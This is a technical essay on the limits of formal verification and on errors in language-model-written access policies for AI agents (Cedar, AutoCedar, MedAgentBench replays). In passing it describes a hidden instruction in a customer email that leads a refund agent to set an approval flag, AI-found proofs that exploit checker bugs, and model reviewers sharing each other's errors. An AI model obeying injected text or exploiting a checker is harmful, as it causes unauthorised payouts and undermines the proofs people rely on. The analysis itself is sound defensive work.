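This is a strong guarantee that nobody will lose data, but two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. That is one reason lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format. The equation also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker would send other data. A version of the theorem in a June 2026 presentation by Lean (2026) replaces the one-gigabyte limit with a maximum size that the caller chooses.

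In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes had a Claude agent attack lean-zip. He first removed the theorems and documentation because the agent might give up if it learned the code was verified. The agent ran the program more than 105 million times on random and malicious files over about 19 hours and found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. But a 156-byte zip file with a declared content size of several exabytes made the program try to reserve that much memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program first compares the declared size with the size of the file.

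The crash came from the part of lean-zip that reads zip archives, about which the AI agents had proved nothing. Their theorems were true and properly worded, but none ruled out a small malicious file crashing the program. A buyer who heard only that the software was "verified" would probably have assumed that one did.

A policy has the same kind of gap if it has ceilings for refunds but none for exporting the customer list. A report that every ceiling holds would be true, but anyone who had not read the list of ceilings could easily think the report covered the whole policy.

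### False assumptions: what lies around the verified part

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay in agreement even if messages arrive late or a machine fails. The researchers reviewed and tested the code and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, some returned wrong results to users, and some invalidated the guarantees the proofs were supposed to provide.

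Faria (2017) objected in a mailing-list post that this result could mislead without another passage from the same paper. The researchers had spent more than eight months looking for bugs, including in the verified protocols (the procedures by which the computers reach agreement), and found none in those protocols. The bugs were in the specifications, in the tools, and in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.

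A false assumption does its damage in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the operating system. A proof might assume that the operating system delivers each message complete or not at all. If the shim sometimes passes on half a message, the theorem no longer applies, and the verified part can fail even though every line of it is as the proof requires. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the bugs to broken assumptions of many kinds.

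Some of the bugs should instead be classed as wrong or missing properties. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of course notes on the paper, points out that a specification can promise too little or too much, and gives the example of whether a system carries out a request at most once. A refund system that guarantees only "at least once" could pay a customer twice.

The more serious bug that Claude found while testing lean-zip was also outside the proofs. It was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs, which is written in C++. To store $n$ bytes the runtime reserves $24 + n$, using 64-bit numbers that wrap around to zero after $2^{64} - 1$. A malicious zip file can set $n$ to exactly that maximum, and then

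$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}.$$

The runtime reserves 23 bytes, and the program then reads a file of any length into them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. The flaw affected every version of Lean up to that point. No proof about lean-zip could have revealed it, because those proofs assume that the runtime works.

Formal verification also assumes that the program checking the proof is correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) presented a proof short enough for a screenshot, which Lean 4.33.1 accepted only because of a bug that a later version fixes. Anthropic's genuine formal proof of the theorem has 13 million lines. The bug is no reason to doubt ordinary Lean proofs, which were not written to exploit bugs, but it is more of a concern for proofs that an AI system finds by trying anything the checker accepts. Several people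 have written independent checkers for Lean, and a proof that passes all of them is less likely to depend on a fault in one.

For a Cedar policy, the technical assumptions include a correct solver and complete data about users and customers. It is easier to overlook an assumption about what a value means. The refund shop's ceiling requires `managerApproved` to be true for any refund above 100 dollars, and a solver can prove that the policy respects it. The shop takes a true value to mean that a manager has approved the refund. Suppose the shop lets a language model issue refunds through a gateway, and the model fills in `managerApproved` when it calls the refund tool. A model that misreads a conversation, or follows an instruction that a customer has hidden in an email, can set the value to true. Cedar will then allow a 500-dollar refund that no manager has seen, even though the proof is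 still correct.

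## How AI-written policies go wrong, and which errors automatic checks catch

Recent language models rarely write policies that a validator rejects. In Zhou and colleagues' test, most errors concerned which requests the rules allowed. Such errors tend to fall into a few types.

### Common translation errors

The simplest error is to drop a condition. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) reports that models leave out qualifiers such as "for their team" or "when assigned". Models also replace a particular person with a role, so that a sentence about "the assigned nurse" becomes a rule for every nurse. Such a rule uses real attributes and applies to some requests but not others, so it passes schema validation and every check that doesn't depend on what the policy was meant to do. A ceiling (an upper limit on what the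 policy may allow) that restricts access to the assigned nurse would catch the error, and the solver would return a request from another nurse that the rule wrongly allows.

A pattern for resource names can be too broad. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, an administrator wants developers to read project files. The model allows access to everything whose name starts with "project-", instead of only the contents of the folder "project-data". The pattern would also give access to a folder called "project-salaries". A ceiling catches this error too, but whoever writes the ceiling has to know which folder the administrator means, and the administrator did not name it in the request.

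Models also generalize too broadly from examples, as when "logs and backups" becomes every folder with "log" in its name, including "catalog-prices". The opposite mistake is to cover only particular cases. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) includes Cedar rules for an AI agent that works with medical records, with comments on earlier versions. One rule is meant to stop the agent from retrieving more records than it needs. An earlier version listed particular numbers of records to block and so missed others, including 75 and 1,000. The agent's arguments reached Cedar as a single string of text, and Cedar can search text for a pattern but cannot compare the numbers in it, so nobody could have written a rule that set a maximum. Once the schema declared the count as a number, the rule could forbid anything above 50.

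If a sentence implies that users belong to departments, a model may refer to a user's department even though the schema has no such attribute. Schema validation reliably catches this error, but not a wrong choice among attributes that do exist, such as using a nurse's role instead of her assignment to a patient.

Exceptions cause errors in both directions. The medical agent's written policy lets it mark an order as urgent only if the user has asked for that. One of Mondl and colleagues' earlier rules blocked every order marked "stat", the medical term for immediate, even when the user had asked for it. Catching this error would have required a floor, such as "the agent must be able to place an urgent order that the user requested". The rule was neither contradictory nor vacuous, and it could not break a ceiling because it only denied requests.

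An exception can also turn into a permission. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* presents one such translation as correct. A bank's rulebook says not to initiate a transfer unless the caller has verified their identity for that account in the past 15 minutes. The tool turns this into a rule that permits a transfer if the caller has done so, which makes verification sufficient when the rulebook only made it necessary. The two have the same effect as long as no other rule permits transfers. If a colleague later adds a rule that permits small transfers, unverified callers can make them. A forbid rule with the same exception would still block those transfers.

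Plain prohibitions can disappear in a similar way. Given a sentence such as "nurses are not allowed to change prescriptions", models often write only a default denial and no forbid rule, according to Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy. The decision is right for now, but the prohibition is lost as soon as another rule gives nurses wider access. Intent-free checks are misleading here, because they would warn that the forbid rule in a correct policy has nothing to block yet, but would give no warning about the faulty policy.

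| Error | Example | Schema validation and intent-free checks | Comparison with a specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | "The assigned nurse" becomes any nurse | Miss it | A ceiling catches it |
| Pattern too broad | "project-" for "project-data" | Miss it | A ceiling catches it |
| Generalizing from examples | "Logs" becomes every name containing "log" | Miss it | A ceiling catches it |
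| Invented attribute | A department that the schema lacks | Schema validation catches it | Not needed |
| Exception left out | No urgent orders, even on request | Miss it | A floor catches it |
| Prohibition left out | No forbid rule for nurses | Miss it | A ceiling catches it once another rule grants the access |
| Wrong boundary | "$500 or less" becomes less than 500 | Miss it | A floor catches it |

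The last example comes from AWS's documentation. A solver can detect some of these errors if they are drastic enough. For example, a model that reads "no refunds above 100 dollars unless a manager approves" as granting approved refunds may write the forbid rule but no permit rule. The policy then denies every request, and the check for complete denial reports it.

### How often models change a policy's meaning

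The round-trip experiment, in which models from 2025 rebuilt AWS policies from their own explanations, gives some idea of how often errors occur. Even the best model, xAI's Grok 3, changed the meaning of about 37 of the 587 policies and correctly predicted only about two-thirds of individual decisions.

The best model was much better at rebuilding policies than at predicting their decisions. Vatsa and colleagues' suggestion that describing a policy is easier than writing one doesn't explain this gap. A likelier reason is that a model can rebuild a policy phrase by phrase. It can turn a "deny unless" clause into English and back without working out which requests the clause affects, which it must do to predict a decision. If so, a good round-trip score is weak evidence that a model understands the policy, and asking a model to review its own draft is a poor substitute for using a solver.

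Vatsa and colleagues give two different ranges for the share of policies that reasoning models rebuilt equivalently, 86.4% to 93.7% in one sentence and 36.0% to 93.7% in the next. They describe Claude as an outlier that explained policies well but rebuilt them badly, so 36.0% is probably Claude's score, and the first range probably leaves it out. Models without a reasoning stage rebuilt 15.4% to 45.8% of policies equivalently.

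In a September 2026 study, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy tested a system that turns sentences about access into policies in a different language, Rego. The system splits each sentence into the decision, who it concerns, the action, the resource, any condition and the purpose. It checks these parts against a schema before a model writes the policy. On 372 sentences, the system got 50.3% of the policies correct, compared with 15.3% for a single prompt to the same model.

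"Correct" here means that the policy compiles, satisfies a linter (a program that checks code for style and common mistakes), and passes tests with requests that it should allow and requests that it should deny. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy say that this is not the same as matching the intent. A policy that makes the right decisions fails if its code is untidy, and a policy can pass while being wrong about every request that the tests don't cover. Their system also writes the tests and repairs some of them, so a misreading of the sentence can end up in both the policy and its tests. Only their system received the schema and the linter's feedback, so some of the threefold improvement may just be tidier code.

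The paper's figures for particular errors are better evidence of whether the policies preserve meaning. When a sentence limited access to a record's owner, the single prompt left out that condition 60% of the time. It left out conditions on a record's status 44% of the time. The system never omitted either. The results for prohibitions are less clear, because the abstract reports that the system got 87.5% correct, while a later passage says it reduced such failures to zero.

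### Amazon's correction loop

When a program can detect a model's mistakes, it can send the draft back, which is how AWS describes policy authoring in AgentCore. A model first translates an administrator's English into Cedar. The service then builds a schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools and validates the draft against it, so a rule cannot refer to a tool or an argument that doesn't exist. If the draft passes, Cedar Analysis looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. The model uses the findings to revise its draft.

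The contradictory refund rule required a customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". To fix it, the model may replace "and" with "or", which is what the author meant, or delete the comparison with "Platinum", which leaves Platinum customers without refunds. Both versions pass the check because both remove the contradiction.

PolicyLayer's *policy_generation_list_assets* reproduces the description of one of Amazon's tools, including the results a generated policy can receive. The policy may be valid, invalid or impossible to translate, or it may allow everything, allow nothing, deny everything or deny nothing. None of these results indicates that the policy differs from the sentence it was generated from. By default, the service does not create a policy that has any findings, but AWS offers a setting to ignore them.

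AWS states that the loop "significantly improves the accuracy of the generated policies" and gives no figures. The claim is plausible for models that often invent attributes or write impossible conditions. The gain would be much smaller for the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, because schema validation could have helped fix at most 3 policies in 100, while about two-thirds failed at least one condition of their specification. Cedar Analysis might have caught a few more, but most of the errors in the table above would have passed both stages. The loop may well improve accuracy but leave most of the wrong policies uncorrected. To find out, AWS would have to run the same sentences with and without the loop and compare the results with policies carefully checked by people.

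A newer version of the tool writes policies in Dogwood, the language for rules that depend on earlier actions. It first splits a document into single rules and sets aside those it cannot express, such as an instruction to act in the customer's best interest. AWS says this prevents a policy that "validates cleanly and enforces the wrong thing". The tool then translates the remaining rules, and a compiler checks that each one parses and that every name in it exists. Errors go back to the model for a limited number of rounds.

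That is less checking than Cedar policies get, because Cedar's analysis does not work on conditions about earlier actions. Rules with such conditions are also the easiest to misread. One of the bank's rules blocks a transfer if the total transferred in the past 12 hours would exceed 50,000 dollars. The rule does not specify whether failed attempts count, and the tool counts them. A customer whose transfer of 30,000 dollars fails for technical reasons therefore cannot retry it within 12 hours, even though no money has moved. AWS considers this the safer reading of a cap and advises authors to state whether failed attempts count. It also warns that validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant", and leaves that judgement to the document's owner.

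Other rules fit into a formal language only if someone changes them. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) discusses an airline's agent that must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A program could block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That rule is precise, but it would also block compensation for a customer who wrote "I'd like my money back". Hong and colleagues see this as a trade-off for engineers to make. If a translation tool made that trade-off without telling anyone, the resulting policy would still pass every check.

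### A second model as judge

Formal checks cannot compare a policy with an English sentence, so Mondl and colleagues add a language model to attempt this. Gemini 3 Pro first writes the Cedar rules. A "hard critic" built from Cedar's own tools then checks for syntax errors, schema violations, contradictions and vacuous rules, and returns any errors to Gemini 3 Pro up to three times. Finally, a "soft critic", two passes by the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks whether the rules match the original text.

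In principle, the soft critic can detect a dropped condition or a misread exception, which the hard critic cannot. But its approval is not a proof, and the round-trip experiment gives some reason to doubt how well models work out what a policy does. Mondl and colleagues do not report how many errors the soft critic caught or missed.

They tested the finished rules on tasks from MedAgentBench, a medical benchmark that includes looking up patients' records and ordering medication. Hong and colleagues had already written safeguards for these tasks by hand. The benchmark had no safety policy, so Hong's team had AI models draft one with 88 requirements. The team judged 34 of these enforceable in code and implemented 23. Most of the others needed medical knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

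Hong and colleagues ran a GPT-5 agent on 300 ordinary tasks in three set-ups. In the "raw" set-up, the agent wrote its own web requests to the records system. In the "baseline" set-up, it had eight ready-made tools. In the "guardrail" set-up, the same tools also enforced the 23 requirements. Mondl and colleagues later replayed recorded runs from each set-up through their Cedar rules.

| Set-up | Runs that broke one of the 23 requirements | Tasks completed | Runs that attempted a write | Of those, runs that the Cedar rules blocked |
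|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 39% | 64% | 89 | 89 (100%) |
| Baseline | 23% | 59% | 84 | 79 (94.0%) |
| Guardrail | 0% | 67% | 86 | 85 (98.8%) |

A "write" is any attempt to add something to the records, such as a measurement or a prescription. The 0% for the hand-written safeguards is guaranteed by their design, because they reject every call that breaks one of the 23 requirements, so the completion rate is more informative. Agents with the safeguards completed more tasks than agents with the same tools and no safeguards. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference from the raw set-up was not. Hong and colleagues suggest that agents did better because each refusal came with an explanation, which let them correct the call and try again. The simulated users also had the patient details that the agents needed for authorization, which a real caller may not have available.

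The Cedar rules blocked nearly every run that tried to write anything. Mondl and colleagues attribute the high rate to broader coverage, since their rules enforce more of the written policy than the 23 safeguards do. But a single rule that forbade all writes would have scored 100% in every row. None of these 300 tasks was an attempt to provoke a violation, and the blocked runs may include both breaches of the written policy and legitimate work. The study was designed to measure coverage, not usefulness, so its results don't distinguish between the two. The completion rates don't either. Agents in the guardrail set-up completed about 201 tasks, which could all be among the 214 replayed runs that attempted no write.

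There were also 50 adversarial tasks in which the user tried to manipulate the agent. In all three set-ups, the rules blocked every run that attempted a write. But they also blocked 94% to 100% of such runs on the ordinary tasks, so this result is no evidence that the policy distinguishes malicious writes from ordinary ones.

### What the published rules show

Because Mondl and colleagues printed their rules and counted how often each one fired, it is possible to see where many of the denials came from. The most frequent was a rule that blocks any write until the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed. It fired 416 times. The written policy does ask for this confirmation, so many of these denials may be correct. In live use, however, an agent could have asked the user and then carried on, as Hong and colleagues' agents did after a refusal. A recording cannot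 respond to a denial. (Another rule checks the same confirmation and also fired 416 times. It never changes a decision, and a check for shadowed rules would report it.)

Other denials look excessive. Under the written policy, an agent may repeat a failed write if it can confirm that the first attempt had no effect, and it should ask whether a duplicate entry is intended. The Cedar rules forbid repeated writes and duplicate entries outright. According to the comments, the rules leave out the exceptions because the recorded runs contained nothing that could show such a confirmation. The rule against repeated writes fired 173 times and the one against duplicates 89 times.

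Another rule, which fired 346 times, forbids every tool call while the previous one counts as failed. The written policy tells the agent to stop after an error, report it and propose safe next steps. If a safeguard's refusal counts as an error, this rule prevents the retries that Hong and colleagues credit for their agents' success.

It may also help explain why the rules blocked so many runs that never attempted a write. In the baseline set-up, the rules blocked 173 runs, of which only 79 had attempted a write. In the other 94, agents were looking things up. These totals contradict the claim by Mondl and colleagues that runs without a write attempt cannot be blocked.

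About half of the Cedar rules came from the hand-written safeguards they are compared with, so the comparison is less clear-cut than it seems. Of the 39 forbid rules, 19 cite the written policy and 20 cite Hong and colleagues' code, which Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed. One of the transcribed rules, which fired 280 times, requires any service order that states a priority to be marked "stat". A rule from the written policy forbids "stat" unless the user has asked for urgency. Together, the two rules make it impossible to place a routine order that states its priority.

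A solver would not find that conflict, because Cedar's analysis covers one request at a time and the two rules apply to different requests. The software sends Cedar two requests for each such order, one with the arguments as text and one with them as separate fields. Each rule is satisfiable and neither cancels the other, so the conflict exists only in the program that combines the two decisions.

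The rules block too much in some places and allow too much in others. The only permit rule allows every action, so the agent can do anything that no forbid rule covers. Four of the eight parts of the written policy have no rules because they concern matters Cedar cannot check, such as how the agent presents its clinical reasoning. If the hospital gives the agent a new tool, the agent can use it freely until someone writes a rule against it. Amazon's check for rules that allow everything would flag this permit rule. So would a hard critic that looks for vacuous rules, unless someone had added an exception.

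Several of the forbid rules also rely on values that Cedar cannot check. For example, a separate program decides whether a user asked for urgency by searching the user's messages for words such as "rush" and "hurry". A simple word search would also match "no rush", and no check of the policy would reveal the mistake.

Running an agent under the generated rules and counting completed tasks, as Hong and colleagues did with their own rules, would show how much legitimate work the rules prevent. People could also review the denied calls. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an Amazon service, now in preview, in which a model drafts policies and a team can see which recorded calls a change would block before accepting it. A hospital that tested these Cedar rules in that service would see that they blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried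 to write to a patient's record, and its staff could judge how many of those writes should have gone ahead.

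## Building and approving a specification before the policy is written

A ceiling or a floor would catch most of the errors that models make when they write policies, but someone has to write the ceilings and floors first. AutoCedar, a system by Vatsa and colleagues, turns a requirements document into a Cedar policy. It first has a language model draft the ceilings and floors in small pieces, and a reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves or rejects each piece. A model then writes the policy, but it cannot change what the reviewer approved.

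Writing the specification before the policy matters because a model that can already see a program may describe what the program does instead of what it should do. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models written requirements together with 903 faulty C programs and asked for a specification of each, without mentioning the faults. A specification faithful to the requirement should make the verifier reject the program. Each model produced specifications that did this for only about a quarter of the programs. In 185 cases the verifier accepted a faulty program. The researchers' automatic classification found that 111 of those specifications had adopted the program's mistake and the other 74 were too weak to expose it.

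### From six sentences to floors and ceilings

Vatsa and colleagues explain AutoCedar with the example of a web app on which a musician shares her new album. They ran the example with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and had a model do the reviewing.

An ordinary program first splits the document into sentences and gives each one a tag, and every later piece cites these tags. The model then proposes a schema, one declaration at a time, for the reviewer to approve. In this run's schema, each track had an album, each album had a band, and each band had a set of members.

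Next, the model identifies which requests each sentence constrains. It records them in what Vatsa and colleagues call an intent map, which lists the separate ways to gain access to each action and any restrictions that apply to all of those ways. A request is acceptable if it meets every restriction on the action and all the conditions of at least one way to gain access. To draw up the map, the model has to choose one reading of an ambiguous sentence. For example, "The producer may also download any track" could add a second kind of person who may download, or it could require band members to be producers as well. The word "also" suggests the first reading, and the map records that choice so that a reviewer can object to it.

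Finally, the model writes a Cedar condition for each sentence that needs one:

| Sentence | What it constrains | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The musician is sharing her album | Nothing | None |
| Requests not described are denied | Completes the list of ways to download and to stream | None |
| Band members may download any track | One way to download | The requester is a member of the album's band |
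| The producer may also download any track | Another way to download | The requester is marked as a producer |
| No one may download a track under embargo | Every download | The track is not under embargo |
| Fans may stream a track once it is released | The only way to stream | The requester is marked as a fan, and the track as released |

Before the reviewer sees a condition, Cedar's tools check that it fits the schema, holds for some requests but not all, and never raises an error. These checks don't take into account what the policy is meant to do, so they reject only conditions that would be wrong under any reading. The reviewer then sees each condition in plain English next to the sentence it corresponds to.

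A program computes the floors and ceilings from the approved conditions. Write $b$ for "the requester belongs to the album's band", $p$ for "the requester is a producer" and $e$ for "the track is under embargo". Each way to download becomes a floor, combined with the restriction:

$$F_1 = b \land \lnot e, \qquad F_2 = p \land \lnot e.$$

Since the document denies everything it does not describe, the ceiling on downloads allows exactly what the two floors allow:

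$$C = F_1 \lor F_2 = (b \lor p) \land \lnot e.$$

Streaming has one floor and an identical ceiling. If the document had not ruled out other ways to download, the ceiling would have been only $\lnot e$. When a document doesn't indicate whether its list is complete, AutoCedar asks the reviewer.

### Writing a policy that satisfies the plan

Together the floors and ceilings form a verification plan. Each of them covers one scope, which combines a type of principal, an action and a type of resource. A plan can also contain workflow slices, sets of requests of which the policy must allow at least one. AutoCedar never computes these itself, but a plan from elsewhere may include them. A policy $P$ satisfies the plan when

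$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{sem}(P) \cap q_C &\subseteq \mathrm{sem}(C) && \text{for every ceiling } C \text{ with scope } q_C,\\
\mathrm{sem}(F) &\subseteq \mathrm{sem}(P) && \text{for every floor } F,\\
\mathrm{sem}(P) \cap \mathrm{sem}(G) &\neq \emptyset && \text{for every workflow slice } G.
\end{aligned}
$$

Each ceiling, floor and slice takes one solver query. AutoCedar adds one query per scope to rule out runtime errors, so the album policy gets seven checks: three floors, two ceilings and two error checks.

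The model that writes the policy receives the schema and an English summary of the plan. When a draft fails a check, AutoCedar sends back the solver's counterexample and an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy. To demonstrate this, Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule from the finished album policy. The solver found that a producer from outside the band could download an embargoed track, so the instruction was to tighten the policy. In a run on the requirements of CyberChair, a system for managing conferences, the first draft stopped reviewers from reading reviews they had submitted. After an instruction to loosen the policy, the second draft passed all 79 checks. By default, if no draft passes within 20 attempts, AutoCedar stops and returns no policy.

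This search matters less when AutoCedar has computed the plan itself, because the floors are permit rules and a policy that joins them passes every check. As the Verifiable Synthesis Paradox suggests, the model can then do little beyond making the policy easier to read, for example by stating the embargo once as a forbid rule instead of repeating it in each permit. The search is more useful for plans with workflow slices, which the floors alone may not satisfy.

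### Every policy passed its plan, but some plans were wrong

Vatsa and colleagues built CedarBench, a set of 221 tasks that each supply a schema and a plan. They adapted 79 of the tasks from Cedar's example policies and wrote the other 142 by hand to cover features such as delegation, time windows and emergency access. AutoCedar produced a passing policy for all 221 tasks, both with GPT-5.5 and with the older and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, it needed fewer than three drafts and cost less than five cents per task.

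A separate test on 100 of the tasks measured how much the feedback helps. GPT-5.5 passed 85 with a single attempt and only the requirements and schema. It passed 94 with repeated attempts and the solver's own messages, and all 100 with AutoCedar's repair messages. When Zhou and colleagues kept their formal conditions hidden from the models, only about a third of the policies met all of them. Their tasks were different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a fixed target and precise feedback clearly make writing a policy that passes much easier.

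Every CedarBench task comes with a target, so the benchmark does not test whether AutoCedar can work out the right one. Vatsa and colleagues tested that on 200 further cases with gold policies, built independently and treated as correct. They combined reviewed rules from 43 domains into structured specifications, and a program compiled each specification into a gold policy. A language model then rewrote each specification as an ordinary written requirement. AutoCedar and direct generation, in which a model simply writes the policy, both used GPT-6-Luna and received the requirement and the schema.

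| Outcome | AutoCedar | Direct generation |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the gold policy | 178 | 132 |
| Not equivalent | 19 | 68 |
| No policy | 3 | 0 |

Some of this large improvement may come simply from AutoCedar calling the model many times for a task that direct generation does in one call. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements were more explicit than real ones tend to be, so results on real documents could be worse.

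All 197 policies that AutoCedar completed passed the plans it had generated for them, including the 19 that did not match the gold policy. In each of those 19 cases, the plan was wrong. In 16, the floor required access that the gold policy denies. In two, the ceiling ruled out access that the gold policy allows, and one plan had both faults.

In all 19 cases, the gold policy itself would have failed the plan. In the 17 with a faulty floor, if the model had written the gold policy, the solver would have reported a failed floor and AutoCedar would have prompted the model to loosen the policy. This would have made a safe policy unsafe, and the verification step would then have certified it. An overly strict ceiling does less harm to security, and the people it locks out will probably complain.

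In another experiment, AutoCedar had to write its own schemas for real requirements from education, conference management and healthcare. Vatsa and colleagues derived 316 access requests and their correct decisions from these requirements. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of the requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation's schemas could express 253, and its policies decided 109 of those correctly. Almost all of its wrong decisions were on the healthcare requests, where it got only 51 of 189 right. On the other two sets it decided 58 of 64 correctly, so its main weakness there was that its schemas could not express some requests.

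### Mistakes that later checks cannot see

The solver can only analyze distinctions that the schema contains. Vatsa and colleagues point out that if a schema had stored "band member" as a role, a member of any band could have downloaded the album. No later check would find the mistake, because the plan and the policy would use the same role.

Their run avoided this for the band but not for the producer. The reviewing model approved the condition `principal.isProducer`, a yes-or-no attribute that doesn't identify whose producer the user is. If the app hosts several albums, anyone marked as a producer can download every track that is not under embargo. The policy passed all seven checks.

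Vatsa and colleagues use the same condition to show how AutoCedar handles corrections. In their example, a reviewer later decides that the sentence covers only this album's producer. Only that sentence goes back to the model, which adds a producer to each album in the schema, and the other conditions stay approved. This takes much less work than reviewing a whole policy again, but someone has to notice the problem first.

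The plan can also follow the document and still produce results the musician may not want. Only fans may stream, so a drummer who is not marked as a fan can download the band's songs but not stream them. The embargo sentence covers only downloads, so the streaming floor requires the policy to let fans stream a track that is marked both as released and as under embargo.

AutoCedar does not check actions that the document never mentions, even when the document denies everything it does not describe, as the musician's does. It applies that rule only to downloading and streaming, so if the app's schema also included deleting tracks, a policy that let fans delete them would pass. For documents with such a rule, giving every unmentioned action a ceiling that allows nothing would fix this.

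A wrongly approved condition can make AutoCedar reject a correct policy. Suppose the refund shop's document lets agents refund "up to 500 dollars" with a manager's approval, but the reviewer approves the condition `context.amount < 500`. The floor and the ceiling then both stop at 499 dollars. A draft that correctly allows an approved refund of exactly 500 dollars exceeds the ceiling, so AutoCedar prompts the model to tighten it.

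### How often models write weak specifications

The larger evaluations of model-written specifications cover ordinary programs, not access policies. The central part of these specifications is the postcondition, which states what must be true of a program's output. A weak postcondition is easy to satisfy, so a verifier may accept the program without establishing much about it.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme figures. In its reproduction of an earlier method for generating verified code, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on one benchmark, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. The method's prompt did not ask for one, so the figure mainly shows that a high acceptance rate can mean little.

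Models also omit postconditions when the task is to write a specification. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 Java specifications that a verifier had accepted, about 95% of them written by language models. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and only 35.6% had one that both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs. Most of those models are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running gpt-6.1-sol, wrote specifications that verified for 88% of the tasks in one benchmark and met the stricter standard for 60%. The second figure rose to 75% when the agent could run a tool that measured how weak or how strict its specification was.

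Specifications that impose no requirements are easy to detect, and in some settings they are rare. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) flagged only 104 of 7,081 accepted specifications for Rust programs as trivial. Missing guarantees were a bigger problem. One specification, for a function that returns the shortest list in a collection, required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9]. The verifier could prove that 69% of the specifications were at least as strong as a reference. Some of the other 31% may be fine, since a failed proof does not show that a specification is weak.

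Newer models do better when they can test their drafts. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) set 581 tasks based on programming contests and checked the resulting specifications against hidden tests, including inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed every test for 77.8% of the tasks, and two other leading models scored 51% and 58%. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 77% when the tests contained only valid inputs and correct outputs, but 58% when they also contained invalid inputs and wrong outputs. For nearly a fifth of the tasks, its specification passed the first set of tests but also accepted at least one invalid input or wrong output.

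*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower result, with the best model's specifications passing all tests on 28% of problems. To pass, a model had to write a formal proof for each test of correct behaviour. Even for specifications written by human experts, the best model completed these proofs only 30% of the time. The 28% therefore reflects the difficulty of the proofs at least as much as the quality of the specifications.

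AutoCedar's conditions each cover one sentence, which is probably easier than specifying a whole program, and its plans were wrong in only about a tenth of the completed gold cases. But its checks on single conditions miss the same kind of error as a test for triviality. They would reject a condition that lets everyone download a track, but they accept one that doesn't specify whose producer may download it. Omitting a restriction also makes a floor require more access, which may explain why most of the wrong plans required too much.

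### Who should approve the specification

AutoCedar's guarantee depends on the reviewer, and Vatsa and colleagues have not yet tested AutoCedar with people in that role. In their study, 14 participants saw a requirement, an access request and excerpts from two anonymous policies, and chose the policy that handled the request better. They preferred AutoCedar's policy in 82 of 98 comparisons and the directly generated policy in eight, and in the other eight they called a tie or rejected both. Because the participants were comparing finished policies, they did not have to approve a schema or spot a faulty condition before any policy existed.

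If one model does all the work, it is likely to make the same error at each step. A model that takes "producer" to be a kind of user will write the schema and the condition that way, and will probably find both reasonable when it reviews them. The policy isn't an independent check on how the model read the document either, because AutoCedar keeps revising it until it fits the plan. Agarwal and colleagues measured this weakness by asking GPT-5.3 Codex to judge its own specifications. Of the 191 that had failed a concrete test, it caught most but approved 49, about a quarter.

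A reviewer from another company helps only as far as it makes different mistakes. Suppose the writing model misreads one sentence in ten and so does the reviewer. If their errors are independent, both misread the same sentence 1% of the time:

$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01.$$

If the reviewer also misreads half of the sentences that the writer misreads, the figure is 5%.

Real models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and on screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies built them. As models improve, they may therefore become worse at catching each other's mistakes,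 even though they make fewer.

A second model can still be useful. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%, which still left more than 40% undetected. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from that reviewer's ability rather than its independence. A cheaper outside model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The experiment was small, and the records of Claude's reviews were incomplete.

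AutoCedar makes limited use of this idea. If the reviewing model still objects to the intent map after three rounds, a model from a different family decides which objections to uphold. This second model is used only when the first reviewer has already found a problem, so it cannot catch one that the first reviewer missed. An optional audit of the finished policy by a model from a different family could catch such a problem. It would probably be better to have that model review every schema declaration and condition from the start, so that errors can be found before they shape the plan.

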